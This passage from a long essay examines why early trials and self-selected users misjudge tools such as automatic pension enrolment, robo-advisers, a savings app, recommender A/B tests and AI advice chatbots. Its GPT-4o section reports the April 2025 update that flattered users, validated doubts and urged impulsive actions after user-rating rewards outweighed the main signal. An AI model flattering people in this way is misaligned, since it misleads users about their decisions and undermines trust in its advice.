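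Early studies mostly missed these losses because they measured only people who were still at the firm. Beshears, Choi and Laibson (2018), in *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment*, found that withdrawals offset relatively little of the gain for employees who stayed, at least in their early years. When employees who left were also counted, automatic enrollment raised balances eight years after hiring by only 4 to 5 per cent of one year's pay. Excluding them is similar to excluding the children who withdrew from the diet trial, although the employees mostly left their jobs rather than dropping out of the treatment.

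*The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, presents the new estimate as an example of a published effect shrinking when re-examined. The "Edlin factor" is a rule of thumb for scaling down published results to allow for their usual exaggeration. Choi and colleagues can reproduce a large gain in their own nine firms by using the early methods, but the gain shrinks when they follow the same employees for longer and subtract what those employees lost or withdrew. Selective publication, which accounts for most of the shrinkage in the estimated effects of other nudges, is therefore not the main cause here.

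### How firm the smaller figure is

The estimate comes from only nine firms, and Choi and colleagues say that a larger, more representative sample might give a substantially different answer. They assume that people who leave find another employer with the same plan and repeat their behaviour there. They also count money transferred to another retirement account as saved for good, which probably makes the policies look more effective than they are. Still, at the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, a gain of 0.6 points amounts to 19 per cent of what the earlier cohort was saving, and the intervention costs little.

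The assumption about the next employer hides an effect that depends on how widely firms adopt the policy. Choi and colleagues cite research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that people enrolled automatically in one job become less likely to join the next employer's plan if they have to sign up for it themselves. A trial at a single employer could therefore record a gain that its employees lose after changing jobs, but they would avoid that loss if every employer enrolled them automatically. Wide adoption would improve on the pilot in this respect, though the effect comes from one person moving between employers, not from people affecting one another.

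Debt could also reduce the gain, since people with less take-home pay may borrow more. In a 2024 study cited by Choi and colleagues, John Beshears and others estimate that extra unsecured debt offsets about 20 per cent of the pension savings that automatic enrolment creates. An earlier study with a much smaller sample had found no significant effect on such debt, but its range of uncertainty included 20 per cent. If the offset held at the nine firms, it would reduce the gain from 0.6 points to about 0.5. The 2024 study also found that automatically enrolled people were more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to fall into financial distress, so the extra debt doesn't seem to be a sign of financial trouble. A 401(k) record would show none of these effects because it covers only one account, not the whole household.

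### Who chose a robo-adviser, and who gained

Automatic enrolment signs people up by default, but they have to choose to use a robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments and often carries out the trades. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studies one that an Indian brokerage firm introduced in July 2015. The tool loads a client's shares and uses three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the best expected return for its risk. The mix can include up to 15 other shares. The client then presses one button to make all the trades.

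Clients who used it were similar in age and sex to those who did not, but they invested differently. Over the study period, users logged in 658 times on average, against 433 for non-users, and made 186 trades against 122. They also had more money with the firm, and the shares they bought did less badly. Weighting the users by age and sex to resemble all clients would have corrected almost none of these differences.

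After trying the tool, users held an average of 0.16 more different shares, a negligible change for people who typically held 12. But the effect depended on how many they had owned before. Clients who had owned only one or two roughly doubled the number, their portfolios became less volatile and their returns improved. Clients who had owned more than ten ended up with fewer, traded more and paid more in fees, and their average returns did not improve. A client from either group could therefore have reported their own results accurately and still misled clients in the other group.

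These results compare the same clients before and after they used the tool, and people may try such a tool when they have already decided to change their investments. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore used a marketing campaign in which the firm's advisers telephoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients whom the advisers tried to call on the same day but could not reach. This comparison confirmed the pattern in the number of shares but not the fall in volatility, although their 2019 article still reports less volatile portfolios.

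The comparison is clever but more open to selection bias than the random offer in the Illinois wellness study. Who answers the phone may be close to random, but clients then chose whether to use the tool, and the treated group leaves out those who answered and refused. The unreached group must include many who would also have refused. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who did not would have removed this problem, though the difference would have been smaller and noisier.

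These results suggest that volunteers can make a tool look worse than it would be for everyone. The users already held more shares than other clients, but the people who gained were those with few shares. Suppose the tool is worth 5 points to an undiversified client and −1 to a diversified one. If 20 per cent of users are undiversified, the average gain among users is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. If 60 per cent of all clients are undiversified, the average gain across all clients is 2.6, and the selection term is positive. This calculation assumes that clients who ignored the tool would have followed its advice once they had it, which is a large assumption because they could already open the tool from their online accounts and did not.

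### Hello Digit and the customers with little to spare

Customers of the savings app Hello Digit paid $5 a month and gave it access to their current accounts. Its algorithm analysed their income and spending, calculated how much they could spare, and automatically moved that amount into savings. The company said the app never transferred more than a customer could afford, and it offered a "no overdraft guarantee".

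In August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fined the company $2.7 million. The CFPB found that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts, for which customers' banks charged fees, and that the company received daily complaints about them. The company had promised to reimburse such fees but often refused. It had also kept a significant part of the interest on customers' savings after saying it would not.

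The company's owner, Oportun, disagreed with the regulator but settled. According to Banking Dive, Oportun replied that a transfer had caused an overdraft fee less than 0.008 per cent of the time, and that it owed 1,947 customers about $35 each. The CFPB counted nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement since 2017. These figures measure different things. CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* limits the compensation to customers whose requests the company had denied, while the 70,000 presumably include requests that it paid and some that had no basis.

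Oportun's figure of 0.008 per cent may well be right, but it is the share of transfers that cause an overdraft, and each customer has many transfers. If the app makes two a week, or about 100 a year, roughly 0.8 per cent of customers have an overdraft in a year. The risk would also be uneven, because a customer who always has $3,000 in the account is in no danger from a transfer of $20. If all the overdrafts fall on the tenth of customers with the lowest balances, about 8 per cent of that group have one each year.

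A reviewer with a comfortable balance could therefore use the app for years without finding fault. The failure could not occur in that account, just as Summer Yue's agent could not run out of room in her toy inbox. Yet the people most exposed were probably close to the intended market, since the app was for people who had trouble saving on their own.

In the app's favor, FF News reports the company's claim that its members had saved $7 billion since 2015, and many of them were surely glad of it. But that total is the customers' own money, so it can't be compared directly with a $35 fee, which is a loss. It also includes whatever they would have saved without the app and does not subtract later withdrawals. A fair comparison would weigh the fees against the additional saving, and neither side published an estimate of that.

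### Financial guidance that depends on the question

Hello Digit read its customers' accounts, whereas a chatbot usually has only what the user types. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, Blumberg (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which more than half of Americans said they had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40 per cent had worked with a human adviser. She describes research by Choukhmane, Tim de Silva of Stanford and two colleagues on where such advice would lead if people followed it for life.

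They asked 1,000 adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending, saving and investing. They then simulated people who earned money, lost jobs and lived through stock market slumps, repeatedly putting those prompts to models from OpenAI and Google and following the advice. For comparison, they repeated the simulation with prompts like those an economist would write, which stated age, income, savings and assumptions about the future.

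The advice was mostly good, whoever had written the prompt. The models advised people to save while they worked, hold diversified funds and take less risk with age. Many of the simulated people retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40 per cent of the prompt writers had less than $10,000 in savings. The answers also covered things that users had left out, such as the need for accessible cash, which came up in 83 per cent of answers although only 6 per cent of users had mentioned it. The advice was weaker when people's circumstances changed. After a job loss, the models advised people to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings to fall back on.

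Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the models recommended saving less when prompts were written by people who had never used AI for financial advice. Simulated followers of that advice were almost $100,000, or 6 per cent, poorer at 60 than those who followed the advice given to experienced users. Prompts by people with less financial knowledge left followers about $50,000 poorer, as did prompts by women. About two thirds of the gap between women and men came from what they wrote, and the rest arose because the models changed their advice when the researchers labelled an identical prompt as a woman's.

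These gaps show that one system can be worth different amounts to people who differ only in how they ask. Less wealth at 60 does not necessarily mean the advice was worse, because some of the gaps reflect a smaller share in stocks, which is a reasonable choice for someone who dislikes risk or expects to need the money. The gaps also don't show that anyone would be worse off for asking, since even the poorer followers may have done better than they would have without AI.

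This creates a problem for early trials, because early users have more practice. Suppose a system raises wealth at 60 by $300,000 for experienced users and $200,000 for newcomers, roughly the gap the researchers found. A trial in which nine tenths of participants are experienced would show an average gain of $290,000. If only a fifth of later users are experienced, their average gain from the same system would be $220,000. In the notation, z = 1 covers different treatments, since what a person receives depends partly on what they write.

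Whether the gap would last depends on its cause. If practice teaches people to ask better questions, today's newcomers will catch up, much as employees without automatic enrolment did. If people who are good with money were simply the first to consult AI about it, later users will keep getting less from it. The study cannot separate these explanations because it compares different people at one time. An agent with access to a bank account might also narrow the gap, because it can look up a balance that the user forgot to mention, though not whether the user hopes to stop work at 55.

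The method can partly avoid volunteer bias, because people can write down what they would ask a system without adopting it or even liking it. A developer could collect prompts from a random sample of the public and run them all before release to see how the system answers people who would never have joined a trial. This would not show whether those people would act on the answers. The simulated people always followed the models' advice, but most employees in the 21 savings plans did not let even an automatic increase go through.

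### People who choose a tool and people who receive it

At the company Madrian and Shea studied, if employees before and after the change to automatic enrolment were alike, 49 per cent would have joined the plan anyway, 37 per cent joined only because it was the default, and 14 per cent stayed out. The policy exists for the 37 per cent, but a trial that asked for volunteers would include none of them.

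Staying with a tool is also stronger evidence that people like it if they chose it than if they received it by default. Of the people who chose Save More Tomorrow, 80 per cent stayed with it through three raises. This was fair evidence that they liked it, since they had already shown that they would act on a preference. An employee who stays at a default contribution rate of 3 per cent may approve of it, may take it for advice or may never have opened the letter about it. Similarly, if an AI agent came switched on with every new phone, the number of people who left it on would be weak evidence that they liked it.

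A chatbot's suggestion can work like a default even for people who chose to ask. Vanguard's investment products appeared in 6 per cent of the models' answers, although fewer than 0.4 per cent of the prompts mentioned the company. A Vanguard fund may be a sensible answer for one saver, but if many millions of people accept the products a model suggests, any pattern in its suggestions will direct a lot of money. De Silva warns that developers may have an incentive to influence which products people buy.

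Automatic enrollment would also have made Hello Digit's fault more serious. Its customers had chosen to sign up, and some watched their accounts closely enough to complain. If the same algorithm had been switched on for everyone at a bank, it would have reached more people with almost nothing in their accounts, and fewer of them would have known what was taking the money.

An experiment can measure the two effects separately by randomising people into three groups: one without the tool, one whose members may sign up for it and one whose members have it unless they opt out. Say that 20 per cent of the second group sign up and that the group's average outcome is 0.4 points above the first group's. Those who signed up then gained an average of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 points. If 85 per cent of the third group keep the tool and the group's average is 0.7 points above the first group's, the extra 0.3 points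 come from the extra 65 per cent of people, who gain an average of 0.3 / 0.65, or just under half a point. A developer who had results only from the people who signed up, and expected everyone to gain as much, would overestimate the gain for this extra 65 per cent by a factor of about four.

The second division is valid only if the people who would have signed up anyway do equally well when they are given the tool by default. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, they probably did not, because some who would have chosen to save more than 3 per cent stayed at the 3 per cent default instead.

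## Recommender tests and the ChatGPT update that test users liked

A savings plan takes years to show results, but a company can see within days how people respond to a change to its website. Recommender systems, which choose the books, videos or posts each person sees, depend on such responses. They are a useful precedent for life-managing AI because companies use the same ratings and clicks to judge a new version and to train it, so if a company misinterprets them, the mistake can end up in the product.

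### The first people to review a book

Li and Hitt (2007; journal version 2008), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, followed the Amazon ratings of 2,203 hardback books published between 2000 and 2004. The average rating fell over time for 71 per cent of the books and rose for 18 per cent. The curve that best fitted all of them together was

average rating after T weeks = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156 T).

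A typical book therefore started at about 4.3 stars out of five and lost half its early advantage in four and a half weeks. The curve tracks the average of all reviews so far, including the enthusiastic early ones, so each week's new reviews must have averaged below the curve.

Li and Hitt's explanation is that people buy a new book early because of something they can see beforehand, such as the author's name, and an author's fans tend to enjoy the next book more than other readers do. In their model,

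early bias = ρ × σ × k,

where ρ is the correlation between people's keenness to buy and their opinion of the book once they have read it, σ is the standard deviation of those opinions across everyone, and k is how many standard deviations keener than average the early buyers are. If ρ is 0.3, σ is one star and k is 1.4, the first ratings are 0.42 stars too high. With the sign reversed, this is the selection term, so the formula also applies to the first users of an AI agent. The bias is zero if keenness has nothing to do with benefit. It is negative if the keenest buyers are the hardest to please, which Li and Hitt think may be true of some commercial software.

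Ratings were more likely to fall when the author had already published many hardbacks, and so presumably had more fans. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which might have come from the author's friends or publisher, made almost no difference.

Later buyers apparently did not allow for the fans' enthusiasm. For 427 of the books, the average rating dropped below its long-run level before recovering. On average, the dip came between the sixth and nineteenth weeks and was about 0.16 stars deep. Li and Hitt attribute it to disappointed readers who had trusted the first reviews. They estimate that inflated ratings led about 135 people per title to buy in the first six weeks. That figure is rough because they had to infer sales from Amazon's sales ranks.

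Even the long-run average covers only people who chose to buy the book, so it is still an average for volunteers.

### When the old and new algorithms share data

A company can avoid self-selection among its users with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users a new version and others the old one. But recommendation algorithms often keep learning from a shared pool of data during the test, so each learns partly from what people did while using the other. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

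A hypothetical video site has a million users, each of whom watches ten recommended videos a day. The old algorithm picks nine that similar people have already enjoyed and one that is too new to have any ratings. People enjoy 60 per cent of the proven videos and 20 per cent of the untried ones, so the average user enjoys 9 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.6 videos a day. The new algorithm recommends only proven videos. The company tests it on 1 per cent of users, and those 10,000 people enjoy an average of 6 videos a day, an apparent gain of 0.4.

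The other 990,000 users were still watching untried videos, and the new algorithm used their reactions to identify good recent ones. Once everybody has the new algorithm, nobody watches untried videos, and the proven ones become outdated. If the share of videos that people enjoy falls to 50 per cent, the average user enjoys 5 videos a day, 0.6 fewer than before the change.

A test can also make a better algorithm look worse. Suppose the new algorithm recommends two untried videos a day instead of one. Its test users enjoy only 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.2 videos a day, 0.4 fewer than users of the old algorithm. The test hardly shows the benefit of trying more videos, because its 10,000 users raise the number of trials across the site only from 1 million a day to 1.01 million, and users of both algorithms benefit from the discoveries. If everyone used the new algorithm, there would be 2 million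 trials a day. If this raised the share of proven videos that people enjoy to 70 per cent, the average user would enjoy 6 videos a day, 0.4 more than with the old algorithm, but a company relying on the test would have rejected the new one.

Brennan and colleagues model a user's outcome as the algorithm's own quality plus the value of the data it gets from other users. Leaving aside the number of items available, and assuming that each user's data help both algorithms equally,

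effect of switching everyone = (β₁ − β₀) + W(γ₁ − γ₀).

Here β is an algorithm's quality with a given set of data, γ is the value of the data that its users generate, and W is how strongly other people's data affect the average user. Subscript 1 marks the new algorithm and 0 the old one. An ordinary A/B test measures only β₁ − β₀, because both groups draw on the same data. In the example with two untried videos, the measured part is −0.4 and the missing part is +0.8. The missing part is a form of interference, even though the users never meet or compete for anything.

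Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the most severe cases, an ordinary A/B test exaggerated how often people took up an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. The error usually shrank as the algorithm's share of users grew, so it is most worrying in small tests, such as those on 1 per cent of users. They also examined a live test in which a large recommender system promoted recently published content in some countries but not in others. In countries without the change, people engaged more with recent content if their tastes overlapped with those of the countries that had it. One would expect this if data were leaking between the groups, though Brennan and colleagues accept that their before-and-after comparison does not rigorously prove it.

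One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own users. In a 1 per cent test, however, the new algorithm would have about a hundredth as much data as the old one and would look worse than it is. For a fairer comparison, the company can test it against a separate copy of the old algorithm, trained only on another 1 per cent of users, and leave the remaining 98 per cent out of the analysis. Even then, the algorithm that performs better with so little data may not perform better with much more.

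A stricter design also divides the videos, so that each group of users sees only its own share of them. In the main simulations this removed the most bias, but it gave both algorithms fewer videos to recommend. Alternatively, the company can randomise whole countries or other clusters of people with similar tastes. Clustering removed the least bias in those simulations and gave less precise estimates, but it did not leave either algorithm short of data. The company could also switch all its users back and forth between the two algorithms. This is in effect an N-of-1 trial on an entire platform, and it has the same problem with carryover.

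Tests of an AI agent that pools its users' experience would also be vulnerable to symbiosis bias. A version that called only garages already known to answer would do well in a small test, as long as everyone else's agents kept finding new garages that answer.

### What people click on and what they say they want

A test can also measure the wrong outcome. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by liking, replying or lingering. In its own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a plain list of the latest posts from accounts they followed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see the posts this ranking chose.

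In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the plain list (by 0.18). Milli and colleagues scored the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. If these scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, the overall preference is equivalent to 5 tweets in 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes", and the political result to about 14 in 100 moving the other way. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard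 deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17).

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, but a newer study with quotas for party and ethnicity found a related mismatch. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with theirs, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

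Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People's likes and reposts mostly fitted their stated values, but their replies fitted them much less, perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so people who argue with posts could be shown more posts they object to. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers analysed likes, reposts and replies from only 149 participants.

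People's stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to their considered interests. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's 20 or so tweets by stated preference. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing posts from the other political side, and hostility towards that side remained about as common as before. A larger pool of tweets might have given a better result, since it could have included civil posts by opponents for people to choose.

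### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had more evidence than clicks to judge by when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

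OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

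To see how this could happen, suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer wins as long as w is less than a third. Three changes that each shift 12 per cent of the weight to user ratings would look safe when tested separately, but together they raise w to 36 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.708 to 0.692.

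Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that decided whether a model could launch measured sycophancy. Staff with long experience of the models also tried it, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite four employees who said these users were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. They also report a sharper internal warning than OpenAI describes, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and that staff set up a channel to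 discuss its sycophancy.

OpenAI weighed these misgivings against the favourable numbers and released the update because test users had responded well. The roll-out began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints came at once. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

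Self-selection is unlikely to explain the A/B result, because the company decides who gets the new version. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests symbiosis bias either. The test probably showed correctly whether people liked the update, and a test on ten million people would have given the same result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, so the average rating may well have stayed high after the release.

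Flattery is also easier to recognise when people can compare answers. Someone who is told that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but when thousands of people post their conversations online, they soon notice that ChatGPT calls everyone's ideas brilliant. The user in a single-user trial of an AI agent cannot make this comparison, because they see only the advice that the agent gives them.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

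OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability or similar behaviour, even when an A/B test looks good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Some updates would have an extra test phase with volunteers who give feedback. These volunteers would also be self-selected and might have liked the April update as much as the A/B group did, so the value of this phase depends on what OpenAI asks them.

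The best later evidence concerns GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on fixed test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less frequent for free users and 75 per cent less frequent for paying users. These tests measured how often the model was sycophantic rather than whether users liked it, and that information was missing in April.

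The improvement is substantial, but OpenAI measured it itself and called the A/B figures preliminary. If the tests scored sycophancy much as the training did, they could miss the same kinds of flattery. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that sycophancy had improved but "still isn't great". In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent.

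OpenAI also seems to have kept testing for sycophancy. When users found GPT-5 too formal, the company made it friendlier and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A user quotes the announcement in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, June 2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. The demand does not establish that the company did anything wrong.

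Other companies' models flatter people too. Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A trial whose participants mostly asked about their careers could miss most of the sycophancy.

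### Releasing in steps

One can reply that no test before release will find everything, so a developer should release a product in steps, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. The events of April 2025 partly support this. Ordinary users exposed the flattery in two days, after weeks of preparation had failed to, and the update was fully available for only about three days before the rollback began. If OpenAI had stopped at 1 per cent of its users, the flattery would have reached about 5 million people instead of up to 500 million. Waitlists for AI agents such as Claude Duet also keep the first release small.

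Releasing an update to 1 per cent of users first is much like running another A/B test, and the A/B test results had already been favourable. The extra stage helps only if the company measures something the A/B test did not, such as complaints. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 normally complains each week and that the update raises this to 1 in 10,000. Among 500 million users, the usual weekly total is 5,000 complaints. With the update on 1 per cent of accounts, the total is 4,950 + 500 = 5,450, a rise of 9 per cent that could be mistaken for normal variation. If the company sorts the complaints by version, it can see the tenfold difference in the complaint rate.

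Releasing in steps works best when harm appears fast, somebody notices it, and the company can undo it. For example, if a shopping agent orders everything twice, customers see the second parcel within days and complain, and the shop takes it back.

A staged release can reach most users before a slow harm appears. If a company starts with 1 per cent of users and doubles the number every month, 64 per cent have the product after six months. A harm that takes six months to develop would only then begin to appear among the first users. Some effects of chatbots may be this slow. MIT Media Lab, in research with OpenAI, found that people who used ChatGPT for long periods each day had worse outcomes, though this was a correlation and the chatbot may not have caused them.

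Monitoring can miss a harm if nobody is looking for it or if the people affected are content. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. It had been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry. During that time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Complaints would not have made up for this, because people can approve of conversations that are harming them. People who do not use the product are even less likely to report harm to its maker, which may have no record of them.

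Releasing an agent in small steps also hides interference, such as competition between agents for garage appointments. A company could first release the agent to everyone in a few towns and compare those towns with others, much as Brennan and colleagues randomise by country. It would have to choose the towns at random, or it would repeat the mistake of judging Opower's energy letters by their first ten sites.

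Restoring an old model changes later answers, but it does not undo what people did because of earlier ones, such as resigning from a job after ChatGPT praised their business plan. An AI agent that pays bills and sends messages creates more such effects, so its developer needs to be able to reverse the agent's actions as well as restore the old model.

People also grow attached to the models they use. OpenAI took a day to withdraw an update that people had used for only a weekend, but withdrawing GPT-4o itself was much harder. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend, and their protests led OpenAI to keep the older model available. OpenAI later set its retirement for 13 February 2026. By then, according to Fortune (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day, and they protested again.

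## Average effects and rare harms of AI advice

The users who protested against GPT-4o's retirement clearly valued it, but their protests do not show whether its advice had helped them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had tried to find out in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 UK residents each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95 per cent answered further questions two to three weeks later.

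### Talking about problems and talking about hobbies

Each participant first chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem from their chosen area with GPT-4o. Its instructions varied in whether to emphasise safety, whether to suggest specific actions or speak generally, and whether to use the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies and interests. Participants completed questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, work and social life before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up, and the researchers combined these measures into one well-being score.

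At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of participants in the eight advice groups said they had acted on the advice, but average well-being in these groups was no higher than in the control group, which had talked about hobbies. Just after the conversation, it was slightly lower, by 0.09 on a type of score that usually has a standard deviation of about 1. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any average benefit over the control group was very small.

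A user can truthfully report taking an AI's advice about work and feeling better afterwards, but cannot know whether a chat about board games would have done as much. In the trial, people who had followed GPT-4o's advice about a problem rated its help about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not, and their well-being had risen more. The control group's conversations about hobbies also contained advice, such as games to try, and 59.5 per cent of the group followed it. They too rated the help about a point higher than those who ignored the advice, and their well-being had risen at least as much. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because nobody can randomise who follows advice.

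Between 6 and 8 per cent of each group had become markedly more anxious or depressed by the follow-up. Without the control group, it would have been easy to blame the advice for these cases, but they were about as common among people who had discussed their hobbies. The comparison is still too imprecise to rule out harm. The control group had only about 240 people at the follow-up, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the trial could have missed the harm if advice had made one user in 50 seriously depressed.

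Every group had a conversation with an AI, so the trial measures what discussing a problem adds to chatting, but not whether either conversation was better than none. The statin trial in which participants took tablets every month had the same gap.

### How far the result extends

A 20-minute conversation is much less exposure to AI than having an agent plan one's days. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single session partly for ethical reasons, and they warn against applying the result to vulnerable people or prolonged use. Other studies have begun to test repeated use. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five days, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares single with repeated exposure to chatbots with varying degrees of relationship-seeking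 behavior.

The trial also used an old model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may give better advice or be more persuasive. Even with this model, adding personal details raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher with those details than without them, but no higher than in the control group. The details came from only a few questionnaire answers, whereas an agent with access to someone's email and calendar has far more information to work with.

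The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They broadly matched the UK census and had not volunteered out of enthusiasm for a particular product, which makes the sample much better than one drawn from a product's waitlist. But they talked to GPT-4o because they were paid to, and people who turn to an AI because they badly need help may gain more from it or come to more harm. Participants were also told to treat the advice with caution. Even so, more than 60 per cent reported following advice that the researchers classed as high-stakes, so people apparently did not become much more careful when the stakes were higher.

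### Twenty-two participants

To protect participants, the researchers trained a small language model on experts' ratings of good and bad advice and used it to check each of GPT-4o's replies before the participant could read it. If this filter flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote another. The researchers later read the flagged replies and judged that 0.09 per cent of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or 0.96 per cent, would have received at least one of these replies.

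The two percentages differ about tenfold because a conversation contains many replies. If each reply has a 0.09 per cent chance of being harmful, a conversation with 11 replies has about a 1 per cent chance (1 − 0.9991^11) of containing at least one harmful reply. Someone who had such a conversation every day would receive about four potentially harmful replies a year.

The number of people harmed could be lower or higher than 22. People can ignore a harmful reply, so some of the 22 may not have been harmed. The researchers reviewed only the flagged replies, so the count leaves out any harmful ones the filter missed. Even the experts whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

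If the rate is right, a pilot with 20 people would probably find nothing. The chance that none of them receives a potentially harmful reply is

(1 − 22/2,302)^20 ≈ 0.83.

About five in six such pilots would therefore record no cases of harm. A pilot would need roughly 310 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

### The rule of three

Usually nobody knows the rate in advance. The developer has a trial with no harm in it and wants to know how high the true rate could be. If the rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

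(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which gives 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a particular disaster in the operating theatre. The paper gave the rule for n above 30 because the approximation is less accurate in smaller samples. For 20 people the exact bound is 14 per cent, so a pilot with 20 unharmed users is compatible with harm to one user in seven. The 95 per cent level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other levels. At 99 per cent, the bound is 4.6/n.

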